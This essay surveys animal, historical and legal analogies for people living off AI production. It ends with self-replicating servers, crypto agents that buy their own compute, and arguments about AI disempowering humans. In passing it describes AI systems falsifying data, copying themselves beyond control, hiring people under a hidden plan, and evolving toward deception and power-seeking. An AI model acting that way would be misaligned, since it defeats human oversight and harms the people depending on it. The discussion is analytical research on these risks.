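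Fisheries that scientists monitor have, on average, done much better than Newfoundland's. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn and colleagues, 2020) covers stocks that supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the levels that managers aim for. Regions with less-developed management had three times the harvest rate and half the abundance.

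This comparison cannot isolate the effect of management, because countries that can afford to count fish can usually also afford to police boats, and they differ from poorer countries in other ways. The timing of the recovery is better evidence. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020), from a University of Washington site that carries Hilborn's newsletter, describes fish abundance falling until the mid-1990s and recovering as fishing pressure dropped. The United States began requiring catch limits and rebuilding plans in 1996, Japan introduced catch limits based on scientific assessments in 1997, and the European Union reformed its policy in 2002.

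Researchers disagree about how far the fish have recovered. *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* (Britten, Duarte and Worm, 2021) compares ten ways of measuring the average state of the stocks, four of which showed no recovery yet. The methods differed, for example, in whether they gave more weight to large stocks or counted every stock equally.

Their figures also show that managers have more control over fishing than over the recovery of fish stocks. The share of stocks that people were fishing too hard fell from 59 percent in 1989, the worst year, to 40 percent in 2016. The share of stocks below their target size fell only from 57 percent in 2007 to 48 percent. Managers can reduce fishing almost at once by keeping boats in port, but recovery also depends on how fast the fish breed, which managers cannot control.

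Global figures, which include poorly managed stocks, are worse. The FAO's 2025 review, as World Fishing reports it, found that people were fishing 64.5 percent of stocks at biologically sustainable levels. Those stocks supplied 77.2 percent of landings, so larger fisheries tended to be in better condition. The FAO's 2026 report puts the share of stocks fished sustainably at 62.4 percent, according to MSC (2026), which certifies sustainable fisheries. The new report covers more stocks and uses a new method, so the lower figure may not mean that fisheries have deteriorated.

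These managers counted the stock, set a limit and stopped people from exceeding it, but they did not steer any fish. The owner in Gordon's remedy for open access has much the same role.

If people lived off AI systems as they do off fish stocks, counting the systems might be the hardest part. Canadian scientists have cod data going back to 1954, but they had to leave tagging results since 2020 out of their assessment because these conflicted with the surveys and catch records. With AI systems, there is the added risk that they might falsify the surveys. Britten and colleagues note that short-term incentives also favour the most optimistic estimate, which allows the largest catch, and that this bias has contributed to past fishery collapses.

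### Honey-hunters and wild birds

In parts of Africa, people find wild honey with the help of the greater honeyguide, a small brown bird that eats beeswax. The bird knows where bees nest but can rarely get at the wax by itself, while people can smoke out the bees and chop open a nest once they find it. Nobody breeds or trains honeyguides, but they call to people and fly from tree to tree toward a nest. University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) notes that the two do not compete, since people take the honey and the bird eats the wax. A Portuguese missionary in what is now Mozambique described the arrangement in 1588.

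Yao honey-hunters in Mozambique attract honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the birds respond to this call in particular. On experimental honey hunts, they played recordings of the call, of arbitrary human words and of another bird species. The traditional call raised the chance that a honeyguide would lead the party from about 33 to 66 percent, and the chance of finding a bees' nest with the bird's help from 17 to 54 percent.

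These figures imply that once birds started guiding, they led people to a nest about four-fifths of the time after the traditional call and about half the time after the other sounds. So the call seems to make birds both more willing to guide and better at it. The experiment measured the value of the signal, but not how much honey people would find without any birds.

The birds' gain is harder to measure. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues, 2022) reports that honeyguides rarely get beeswax without human help, but that nobody has calculated exactly how much they benefit. People sometimes leave no wax, and birds sometimes stop guiding before they reach a nest. In accounts from 14 honey-hunting cultures, honeyguides have also led people to other animals, including dangerous ones such as lions and snakes. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) concludes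 that this is probably not a punishment. The partnership has therefore lasted for centuries without any obvious equivalent of the soybean's sanctions.

### Net fishers and dolphins

At Laguna in southern Brazil, fishers have worked with wild bottlenose dolphins for more than a century. The dolphins drive schools of mullet toward the shore, where fishers stand in murky water with nets. A dolphin's sudden dive shows the fishers when and where to cast. The nets break up the school, which probably makes individual fish easier for the dolphins to catch, and dolphins sometimes pull mullet straight from the nets.

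Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023), in *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, tracked fishers and dolphins with drones, underwater sonar, microphones and GPS wristbands. When dolphins were present, a fisher's odds of catching any mullet on a cast were 17 times as high, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 4 to 300. The average catch was nearly four times as large. Of the 4,955 mullet that fishers caught, 86 percent came from well-timed casts that correctly followed a dolphin's cue.

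*Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability* (Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues, 2026) used sonar counts of mullet over 14 days to test whether dolphins and fishers help each other or simply turn up when mullet are plentiful. Catches were larger when there were more mullet. But more dolphins came on the rising tide, and their arrival drew more fishers into the water, which led to more coordinated casts and larger catches however many mullet there were.

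The dolphins also benefit. In surveys over twelve years, those that worked with fishers had about 13 percent better survival than those that did not, probably because they spent more time near the net-casters and less in parts of the lagoon where other people set illegal nets. Dolphins that did not cooperate were 3.3 times as likely to die in fishing gear. Six of the twelve dead dolphins that washed up between 2016 and 2018 had become entangled in it.

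Much of the benefit to dolphins may therefore be protection from other people. The 13 percent is relative to dolphins that live beside people without cooperating, so it does not show that cooperating dolphins are better off than they would be in a lagoon without people. Similarly, a town that traded with one group of AI systems might do better than its neighbours because those systems kept more harmful ones away, and still be worse off than before AI.

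### Why these partnerships disappear

Van der Wal and colleagues report that four of the seven dolphin populations known to have cooperated with fishers in recent times still do. Partnerships in which people hunted with orcas or wolves have all ended. Honeyguides have lost their human partners in many parts of Africa.

Outsiders caused most of the known endings of cooperation between people and wild animals. In Moreton Bay, Australia, dolphins reportedly stopped cooperating with Aboriginal fishers after European settlers deliberately killed one of the dolphins. At Twofold Bay, also in Australia, settlers killed two of the orcas that helped people hunt whales, and many others left. On the Great Plains of North America, settlers killed the wolves and their prey, and killed or displaced the people who had hunted with the wolves.

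Other partnerships fade because people find substitutes. Beekeeping or shop-bought sugar can replace wild honey, and larger fishing gear can replace a dolphin's help. Where people stopped following honeyguides generations ago, the birds reportedly no longer regularly try to lead them. Conservation has also damaged the honeyguide partnership, because some national parks keep honey-hunters out.

At Laguna the main threat is a shortage of fish. Small-scale and industrial fleets have overfished mullet along the coast, and dolphins and fishers have worked together less often in years when the industrial catch was poorer. Cantor and colleagues used a model to predict that the partnership would die out within 40 to 60 years if mullet numbers crashed. In the model, paying fishers to keep working with dolphins and removing illegal nets saved the partnership when done together, but neither was enough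 alone.

Cheating plays almost no part in these endings, though mathematical models of cooperation usually focus on it. Both sides were still doing their jobs when a third party destroyed something they needed, or when people found an easier way to get food. People who traded with AI systems could likewise monitor them perfectly and still lose their livelihood because another group of machines had bought up the power supply.

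Partnerships are also more fragile when few individuals know how to take part. Only some dolphins cooperate with fishers, and they learn how from other dolphins. *Guides and cheats* (2023) finds that all honeyguides seem capable of guiding people, and therefore predicts that their partnership is less likely to disappear. The death of one helpful dolphin could be a serious loss to local fishers, while honey-hunters would hardly notice the loss of one bird.

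People can keep working with an animal after they stop needing its help. For *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (2025), Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues interviewed 83 honey-hunters and beekeepers and found that hunting with honeyguides was still common, mainly as a pastime for boys herding cattle. The honeyguides do not depend on the partnership. They mostly eat insects, and the species is not threatened, even though people over much of its range have stopped working with it.

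### Sparrows and the motor car

House sparrows in cities once lived largely on grain spilled from horses' nosebags and undigested seed in horse droppings. They lost this food when people replaced horses with cars, though no one had intended to feed the sparrows or to starve them.

Bergtold (1921), in *The English Sparrow (Passer domesticus) and the Motor Vehicle*, described the decline of English sparrows in central Denver. He estimated that at least a thousand had lived around the courthouse fifteen years earlier. On seven visits in October 1919, he saw or heard between 3 and 19. The city's water company supplied water to 5,904 horses in 1907 and 3,832 in 1917. Street cleaners with push carts, who collected almost nothing but horse droppings, picked up 56 percent less per block in 1919 than in 1911.

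The sparrows around the courthouse apparently declined much more than their food did. The figure of a thousand came from memory and may have been too high. Traffic may also have made the streets more dangerous for birds, as Bergtold suspected. But a large fall would make sense if the birds had been eating nearly everything available. If a street produces enough grain for 100 birds, and other animals first eat as much as 40 birds would, there is enough left for 60 sparrows. Cutting the grain by half leaves enough for only 10.

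London has better counts of birds. The naturalist Max Nicholson counted 2,603 sparrows in Kensington Gardens in 1925, and a second count a month later came to 2,595. The Independent gives later totals of 885 in 1948, 642 in 1966 and 544 in 1975. The usual explanation for the first drop is the loss of horses, but Summers-Smith, in *Decline of the House Sparrow*, points out that there was only one count from that period. Nicholson, in *The sad, unheeded message of a vanishing species*, thought the loss of horse traffic might have started the decline but could not explain why it continued.

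The number of sparrows on British farms fell by about 60 percent between 1979 and 1995. Summers-Smith links this to several changes in farming, including pesticides, a switch to sowing cereals in autumn and better grain storage, which left less for birds to eat. The farms were still there, and their output had not fallen.

### Vultures and a cattle drug

South Asia's vultures lived mainly on dead livestock, especially cattle, that people left in the open. In the 1990s they began to die in enormous numbers. In 2004 the American veterinary researcher Lindsay Oaks and his colleagues examined dead birds in Pakistan and traced the deaths to diclofenac, a cheap painkiller that farmers and vets had started giving cattle. Vultures that ate an animal treated shortly before its death could die of kidney failure. By 2007 India had about one white-rumped vulture for every thousand it had in the early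 1990s.

Unlike the sparrows, the vultures still had plenty of food. A small share of poisoned carcasses was enough to kill many of them, because a vulture eats from many carcasses in its life. If a bird has 120 meals a year and one carcass in 200 carries a lethal dose, it has about a 55 percent chance of surviving the year. Vultures usually raise at most one chick a year, so they cannot replace losses on that scale.

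The vultures were useful to people because they disposed of carcasses quickly and for free. This did not protect them at first, because nobody knew the drug was killing them. India, Pakistan and Nepal banned its veterinary use in 2006, after researchers had identified the problem and a safer painkiller, and the vultures' decline slowed. That outcome depended on people discovering the harm and being willing to change a minor habit. People who lived on what AI systems left behind would need the systems to detect such accidental harm, or a way to report it to them.

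### Horses and mules

People fed and housed horses because they needed the animals' work, an exchange the horses never agreed to. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over most of their jobs.

Bergtold reports that the number of horses in New York City fell from 108,036 to 75,740 in the years before 1919. By March 1921 the city had 68,000 motor trucks, which could haul as much as 1.26 million horses could, more than ten times the highest number in his figures for the city. Demand for horses shrank even as demand for transport grew enormously. Human workers could end up in the same position if AI systems created a lot of new work but could do nearly all of it more cheaply than people.

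The comparison with horses is limited because owners decided how many to breed, so a fall in demand led directly to a fall in numbers. AI systems that stopped paying people would not thereby control how many children people had. People can also learn new trades, which cart horses could not. Many horses today live comfortably because people enjoy riding them, which is close to Butler's vision of humans kept as pets, but there are far fewer horses than when people needed them for work.

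### What decided the outcomes

Limiting how much was taken mattered most in fisheries, because overfishing had been a major cause of decline and people could stop it. Even there, cod recovered slowly because cold water and a lack of food had also contributed to the decline. Eating less would not have helped the sparrows, because they ate grain that horses had already dropped, and leaving it uneaten would not have kept horses on the road.

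Usefulness kept the honeyguide and dolphin partnerships going for a long time, but it was unreliable protection. Horses were useful until machines did their work for less. Vultures were still useful when people accidentally poisoned them. Usefulness protected the weaker party only when it was hard to replace and the stronger party recognised it.

Sparrows and horses declined mainly because people adopted motor vehicles, and vultures mainly because people adopted a cattle drug. People did so for reasons that had nothing to do with the animals, which could not have prevented it by behaving differently. How badly each species fared depended partly on what else it could live on. Honeyguides could eat insects instead, and sparrows did better in small towns than in city centres, but South Asia's vultures had little besides livestock.

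These records are hard to apply to AI mainly because people were the more capable party in all of them. This makes the evidence from capture and exchange too encouraging, since fishers decide how many cod to take, and a honey-hunter who loses interest in honeyguides can buy sugar. People living off more capable AI systems would be closer to the position of the honeyguide or the sparrow. The sparrow, vulture and horse cases are better comparisons because the weaker party depends on a stronger one that it cannot steer.

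Those three cases may be too discouraging, because biologists are more likely to investigate a sudden collapse than a species that lives comfortably off human waste, as pigeons and gulls do in many cities. The animals also did not know what was happening to them. Sparrows could not store grain before the horses disappeared, and vultures could not ask anyone to change the drug.

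## History and law: living on income from production others run

People might keep a legal right to part of what AI systems produce, through taxes, shares or pensions, even after they could no longer direct those systems and had nothing left to sell them. These rights could last as long as the AI economy did, if someone could make the AI systems pay.

### A pension from birth

*The Age of Robots*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993), starts from a problem with money. As robots took over farming and manufacturing, people would live by selling services to one another. But the money that buys those services comes largely from people who work in industry. Once robots replaced those workers, money would pile up in the companies, and robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

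Shareholders would escape this, because automation replaces workers, not owners. Moravec expected everyone else to outvote them. He thought governments would tax the robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age until people received pensions from birth.

Moravec argued in his 1999 book *Robot* that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought taxes could prevent this "perhaps for a long while". Joy quotes the book at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). A summary of the book in The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) describes the robot companies as "owned only nominally by people".

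People in Moravec's future still have a lot of control. Only humans can vote, and they write the law into the companies' software, including a duty to suppress any company that breaks it. But Moravec expected companies to leave places that taxed them too heavily, so governments would have to compete for them. And to keep selling to jaded customers, who are also the voters who set the tax, companies would build detailed models of human psychology and steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers".

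### Law instead of shared values

Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about robots' values and more about the law they live under. His 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values* compares the future to choosing a foreign country to retire to. A retiree looks for familiar company, low prices and safety from theft, and has little reason to care about the locals' values. Hanson argues that people will be like retirees once robots are far more capable than they are, with property but few skills to offer. They can live well if the robots respect that property.

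Hanson is hopeful because he expects robots to need law too. If robots settled disputes with people under the same rules they used among themselves, robbing people would weaken the rules that protected robots from one another. Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* therefore recommends that people and robots live among each other and share institutions for keeping the peace.

Suppose an AI system could gain 10 by seizing a pensioner's land. If other systems then trusted it less, and it lost 2 percent of trade worth 1,000, the theft would cost it 20. But the others might conclude only that it robs people, which is no threat to them, and keep trading with it. Hanson's protection works only if AI systems cannot easily treat theft from people differently from theft from each other.

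### How small a share is enough

Economic growth is the best argument that people could live on claims to what others produce. Econlib (2011) argues that in an extremely productive world, people who owned only their labour would be poor, but even a token amount of other property would make them rich by today's standards. It adds that a slight charitable impulse among the better-off would be enough to support those with nothing.

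If people produce 100 units a year before AI, and AI then makes the economy grow by 25 percent a year for thirty years, annual output reaches about 81,000 units. One percent of that is more than 800 units, about eight times what people had when they owned everything.

The share has to hold up, though. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, accepts that people might live well as a class of owners, and that this may be the closest thing to a good outcome for humans. But as the title of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) indicates, Millidge does not expect ownership to protect them. Owners can lose out without anyone seizing their property. If AI managers pay themselves in new shares each year, people keep every share they had but own less and less of the economy:

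| New shares a year, per 100 existing | People's share after 30 years | People's income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80,779 |
| 10 | 5.7% | 4,629 |
| 25 | 0.12% | 100 |
| 35 | 0.012% | 10 |

People gain as long as the economy grows faster than the number of shares. If 25 new shares are issued each year for every 100 existing ones, dilution cancels thirty years of rapid growth. If 35 are issued, people end up with a tenth of what they started with.

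Income also buys less of anything whose supply does not grow with the economy. If a tenth of all output goes to rent for land, people with one percent of all income could rent only a tenth of the land, even if they spent everything on it. They would have far more manufactured goods than before but could still be short of farmland. Owning the land outright would be safer, because they would not have to outbid anyone for it. But land is also the kind of property that those running a growing AI economy would have the most reason to take.

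### Who would enforce the claims?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power, as machines replace them in the economy, culture and government. States have served people partly because they needed their work and cooperation. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police willing to follow orders.

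A state that taxed AI profits and used AI for its police, army and courts would not need its citizens to fund it or to staff those institutions. Moravec's pensions would make this worse in one respect, because people would get their whole income from a state that no longer needed them and could threaten to cut them off.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. People could live off AI indefinitely if relative disempowerment lasted. It might not, because people with no influence cannot defend their income when somebody else wants it.

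The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the conclusion but doubts that taxation is the crucial link. In thezvi's view, ordinary people have mattered more because they could strike, rebel or not be there to do the work than because they paid taxes. Thezvi also disputes Tyler Cowen's assumption that people will control AI systems because they own them, and predicts that many owners will make their systems autonomous because systems that wait for human approval will lose to those that don't.

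Mohseni objects to Hanson's proposal on similar grounds. If a law still binds AI systems after people have lost their leverage, something must be enforcing it. That could be another AI, in which case people depend on how much it cares about them, or a constraint inside the AI systems themselves, which is a form of alignment. A commenter on Hanson's post had made the related point that anyone able to build robots that value obeying the law could also give them other values.

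Legal penalties can work without goodwill, but like the threats in Mohseni's bargaining model, they would matter less as AI systems grew more productive.

### An economy without property

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models an economy with no enforcer, where the stronger can take whatever they like from the weaker. If an AI is stronger than every human and its goals are insatiable, it ends up with everything.

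Gaining strength takes resources, so an AI that starts with nothing has to work its way up. In an economy of ten people with 10 units each, it would start by robbing the weakest. If it needs 6 units to become strong enough to rob each next person, it gains 4 each time and eventually robs all ten. If it needs 12 units for each of the three strongest, it stops after seven. Nobody in this economy has legal rights, but the three strongest keep their property because robbing them would take more resources than it would yield.

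Gans also gives a reason why an AI might choose to stay weak. He assumes that it can gain power only by building another AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would want resources for its own purposes and could take them from its maker. The first AI faces the same control problem that people faced when they built it, so it declines to build the specialist.

The result fails if an AI can make itself stronger directly or build a successor that shares its goals. Copying itself seems an obvious way to build one. The result also offers no protection from an AI that is already powerful, which is the more relevant case for people who have lost control.

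### States that live on oil

Some governments get most of their money from oil and need little tax from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as a warning, while Moravec saw the Gulf monarchies as a model for the age of robots. In Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, foreign workers did the labour, and oil revenue paid for citizens' health care, schooling and undemanding government jobs.

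The political scientist Michael Ross found support for the warning in a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, in which oil wealth tended to go with authoritarian rule. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending reduced people's demands for a say in government, and that oil money paid for repression. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil states were 50 percent more likely than others to be autocracies and more than twice as likely to have civil wars, but that their economies had grown about as fast as other countries'.

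Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link between oil and autocracy in 2011. Because countries with oil might have been autocratic anyway, Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using records that went back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenues that had previously gone to foreign companies. That would fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which depends on the government's income rather than on the oil in the ground. But it also means the evidence covers only a few decades.

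Losing political influence did not always make people poor. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the United Nations places in its highest category of human development.

Venezuela's economy did collapse, shrinking by roughly three quarters between 2013 and 2021, and more than seven million people left. Years of mismanagement had run down the state oil company, which had fired around 18,000 employees after a strike in 2002–03. Oil prices then fell, and American sanctions deepened the crisis. Venezuelans had a claim on the country's oil, but it was worth little once the industry failed. People living off competent AI systems would face less risk of that kind of failure.

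Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it kept taxing its citizens afterward. It puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. Since 2017 the government has aimed to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, roughly the return it expects after inflation, so that spending does not deplete the fund. The fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, so five and a half million Norwegians draw income from companies they do not run in countries they do not govern.

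Claims on foreign assets can survive even when their owners lose control of their own country. When Iraq invaded in August 1990, Kuwait's rulers lost the whole country but kept its investments abroad, which they used to support the government in exile. The United States froze Kuwaiti assets on the day of the invasion to keep Iraq from taking them. Foreign courts and governments had their own reasons to respect Kuwait's property, including attracting investors and protecting their own investments. AI systems might have no such reasons if people had nothing the systems wanted.

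The Gulf monarchies also depend on people more than an AI state would. Their rulers need loyal soldiers and fear revolts. In Qatar and the Emirates, citizens are about a tenth of the population and live partly on the work of the foreigners who make up the rest. The arrangement lasts because the citizens' governments control the police and can deport the workers. People who had lost control of AI would also live on work done by others, but they would have no such power over the AI systems doing it.

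### Owners who lost power

If Hanson is right, a society with strong property law will be slow to rob anyone, because everyone relies on the same rules. The removal of the Cherokee from Georgia is hard to reconcile with this. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. That same year Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and in 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave. Thousands died. Georgia's courts would defend the lottery winners' titles against other settlers, but property law did little to protect the Cherokee.

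The Osage of Oklahoma kept the rights to the oil under their reservation but still lost much of the income. By the early 1920s they were among the richest people in the world, but the law treated many of them as unfit to manage their money and placed them under guardians, usually local white businessmen and lawyers. A government study estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million by 1925. Perhaps two dozen Osage were murdered, some by people seeking to inherit their shares of the oil income. Congress then barred most outsiders from inheriting the shares, which still pay out today. People whose property AI systems managed would need a similar outside authority to intervene, one that the AI systems could not ignore.

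The history of India's princes is a test of the argument from growth. After independence in 1947, they gave up their states in return for yearly payments guaranteed by the constitution. By 1970 the payments came to well under 1 percent of government spending. Indira Gandhi's government tried to end them anyway, but the Supreme Court stopped it. She won a large majority the next year, and parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments. They cost little, but the princes were unpopular and had nothing left to bargain with. Many stayed rich from their own property, some by turning their palaces into hotels.

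White South Africans have kept much more. They negotiated the end of their monopoly on political power while they still controlled the army. They gave it up in 1994, and the 1996 constitution protected property. A 2017 government audit found that white people, then about 8 percent of the population, owned 72 percent of the farmland held by individuals. A law signed in January 2025 allows the state to take land without compensation in some cases, so the arrangement may not be permanent.

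In neighbouring Zimbabwe, the independence agreement protected white farmers' land for ten years. From 2000 the government backed the seizure of most of their farms. When the Supreme Court ruled against it, the government forced out the chief justice. The farmers produced much of the country's food and exports, and the economy suffered badly when they left. The government took their land even though it needed them, so even an AI that depended on people might not always respect their claims.

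Both cases are more favourable than the one people would face with AI. The new rulers were human, had some use for the old owners' skills, and cared what foreign lenders and investors thought. These examples are too few and too hand-picked to estimate odds from, but they suggest that a claim lasts longer when its owners secure it before giving up power, and when someone outside has the means and a reason to defend it.

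### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the driving force and leave out how people respond. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, each loss of influence leads to another. Jedlička objects that the scenario leaves out negative feedback, meaning resistance that grows as the losses do. Societies would probably organise, protest and fight over these losses, and countries would adopt AI at different speeds.

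Expectations could matter as much as the technology. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička suggests that fear of advanced AI could similarly cause social upheaval before the AI arrives, which would make the outcome much less predictable than a steady decline.

This is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which people become dependent without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect competition between firms and states to overcome it. Jedlička's objection has less force once people have lost control. A strike works because employers need the strikers, and a revolt works only if soldiers hesitate or the rebels can beat them. If AI systems did all the work and the fighting, people could be furious and well organised and still have no way to make anyone pay their pensions.

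### Taxing AI while people still can

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. At a rate of 10 percent, the government would collect 10 cents on each dollar billed to a customer. Each country would tax the AI used there, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit.

The motive is that automation shrinks the wages on which governments rely. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of the economy:

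(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much the taxable labour base responds to taxation. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of the economy when owners of capital receive 40 percent of income, but less than 10 percent when they receive 90 percent.

To stop AI companies from under-reporting, the firms that run the data centres would count the tokens. If they could not verify a count from outside, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, they would inspect the model's workings. All this requires data centres to obey the government, and Irwin and colleagues list models that users run on their own machines as an unsolved problem. An uncontrolled system that copied itself onto other people's computers would be even harder to tax.

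The tax would also apply only to sales to final customers, to avoid discouraging investment. AI companies that sold only to one another, like the steel and mining companies that Slate Star Codex imagined, would pay nothing however large they became. Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to a period when people are still the main consumers. In Korinek and Lockwood's later stage, AI systems consume resources for themselves, and governments must decide how much of the AI capital to "harvest". This resembles deciding how much to take from a fishery, except that the AI systems may be able to refuse.

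In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a kind of company that AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. It would have much the same legal rights that Salib and Goldstein proposed for AI systems themselves, and would need a secure digital certificate for each official act. Its main purpose is to establish who is responsible when an AI does harm, but it would also give its owners a legal claim on what the AI systems earn.

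Arbel and colleagues expect AI systems to look after these companies because the systems would need the companies to hold money and computing power. A company that broke the law could lose both, so its AI managers would have a reason to obey the law even if they had no other reason to. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt the scheme voluntarily and want governments to require it. The scheme would protect people most while AI systems had to buy computing power from sellers who checked for a certificate, since a system that could take the computers would not need a certificate.

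## Observation of AI systems in use

An AI system that buys its own computing power and uses its earnings to copy itself would start an AI population that people might not control. Programmers have built early versions, but so far all of them have needed a great deal of human help.

### Servers that pay their own rent

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a network of servers designed to offer freely licensed videos and charge users for them. A server with money to spare rents another server, installs a copy of itself there and transfers part of its money to it. A server about to run out of money sends what is left to the richest server it can find and lets its lease expire. The servers follow fixed rules and do not use a language model to make decisions.

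Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the software in a simulation, with no real customers or earnings. In one run, they gave the first server €10,000 and no income. It had grown to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last of them expired on day 153. At €3.27 a day per server, €10,000 pays for about 3,060 days of service however many servers there are, so a single server that made no copies could have run for more than eight years.

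In the other run, they set the servers' income at ten times the rent, partly because the simulated payment network lost about half the payments. The population stayed mostly between 40 and 80 servers for 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths, until the computer running the simulation crashed. The copying therefore works when money is plentiful, but nobody knows whether customers would pay enough. To cover their rent, the servers would have to charge about €241 a month per terabyte, roughly ten times the commercial price.

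The servers inherited a setting for caution, which determined how much money they kept in reserve before copying themselves. While income was coming in, the less cautious servers multiplied about 50 percent faster. Despite their larger reserves, the cautious ones did not survive better when income stopped, probably because the pauses were short. Selection in good years could leave such a population badly prepared for a long shortage, and anyone living off it would suffer too.

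People supplied the starting money and chose the videos. Every server was rented from the same company and took its software updates from one source that people controlled.

### Breeding agents on a blockchain

The agents of Spore.fun, which a team at the computing company Phala Network launched in December 2024, had to buy their processor time with real money, whereas Ray's wild software would have run on donated time. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed the agents for several months. Each agent was a language model with its own memory, social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. It issued a digital coin that was worth only what speculators would pay, promoted the coin online, and spent the proceeds on computing.

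*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes a system in which an AI agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings if its coins reached a total value of $500,000. An agent that didn't reach that value in time, for example within two weeks, was supposed to destroy itself. People who owned a parent's coins could vote on what its offspring would be like.

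After six days, the first agent's coins had a market value of $40 million and its own holdings were worth $4.3 million, according to the cryptocurrency writer 0xjs. By 18 May 2025, the coins were worth $1.1 million and the agent's wallet held $114,072. It was the only agent still running, as all thirteen of its descendants, over four generations, had stopped.

These earnings came from speculation about the agents themselves. The founding agent wrote more than 17,000 social media posts in about four months but sold nothing that people could eat, live in or use at work. Its developers wrote patches to protect new agents and kept a switch that could shut down any of them. The agents also needed accounts on X, which limits automated posting and can suspend accounts.

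Smaller projects have had similar trouble. *The Graveyard*, by build or die, lists 66 agents that ran until their deposit was gone or a user shut them down. One left a note that it had added a subscription pop-up and had planned to do much more with the email list. *The Graveyard* leaves out agents that are still running, so it does not give a failure rate.

In all of these projects, money went from people to machines, which is the reverse of people living off AI systems.

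### What AI still needs from people

An AI population's independence depends on how long people are away. A data centre could probably keep running for hours or days without anyone touching it, but over decades almost all its output would depend on human work.

In 2024, Meta published unusually detailed figures on hardware faults during the training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. In 54 days, faults in the processors and their memory interrupted training 220 times. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and people had to intervene significantly only three times, but software cannot replace a broken chip. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would develop a fault each year. If every fault were permanent and nobody replaced the chips, half of them would have failed in a little over seven years. The electricity would probably fail much sooner, because power stations and grids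 need fuel, repairs and operators.

Making new chips is harder than swapping out old ones. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers around the world. Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan. To do without people, AI systems would have to run these factories and the mines, chemical plants and transport that supply them.

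Robots can already do some factory work. In 2025, humanoid robots made by Figure loaded sheet metal for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They worked for about 1,250 hours and helped produce more than 30,000 cars. Their forearms failed more often than any other part, and people repaired them. Robots that can load metal are much closer to replacing factory workers than to maintaining a factory full of robots.

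In Lo and Zhao's example, AI systems stop helping people once they can do about a fifth as much repair work as people. Today's systems may be past that point for software faults but are far below it for hardware.

An AI system can need human labour without needing the consent of humanity as a whole. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a piece of design fiction about AI agents that outlive their owners, discusses an agent that hires people online for small jobs without revealing the plan behind them. If one worker refused, the agent would only need to find another. An AI system's dependence on people gives them leverage only if enough of them know whom they are working for and can withhold their work together.

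### Domestic animals or wild ones?

AI systems that copied themselves could become worse partners for humans, depending on which copies survived. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour agents that replace people, deceive others and gain power.

Boudry and Friederich answer that AI is evolving more like dogs than like wolves. People decide which systems to copy and can select for obedience, as breeders do. Even fierce competition need not produce selfish systems if buyers want docile ones. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts as domestication even the evolutionary methods that developers use to improve models and prompts, because people set the tests and control the copying.

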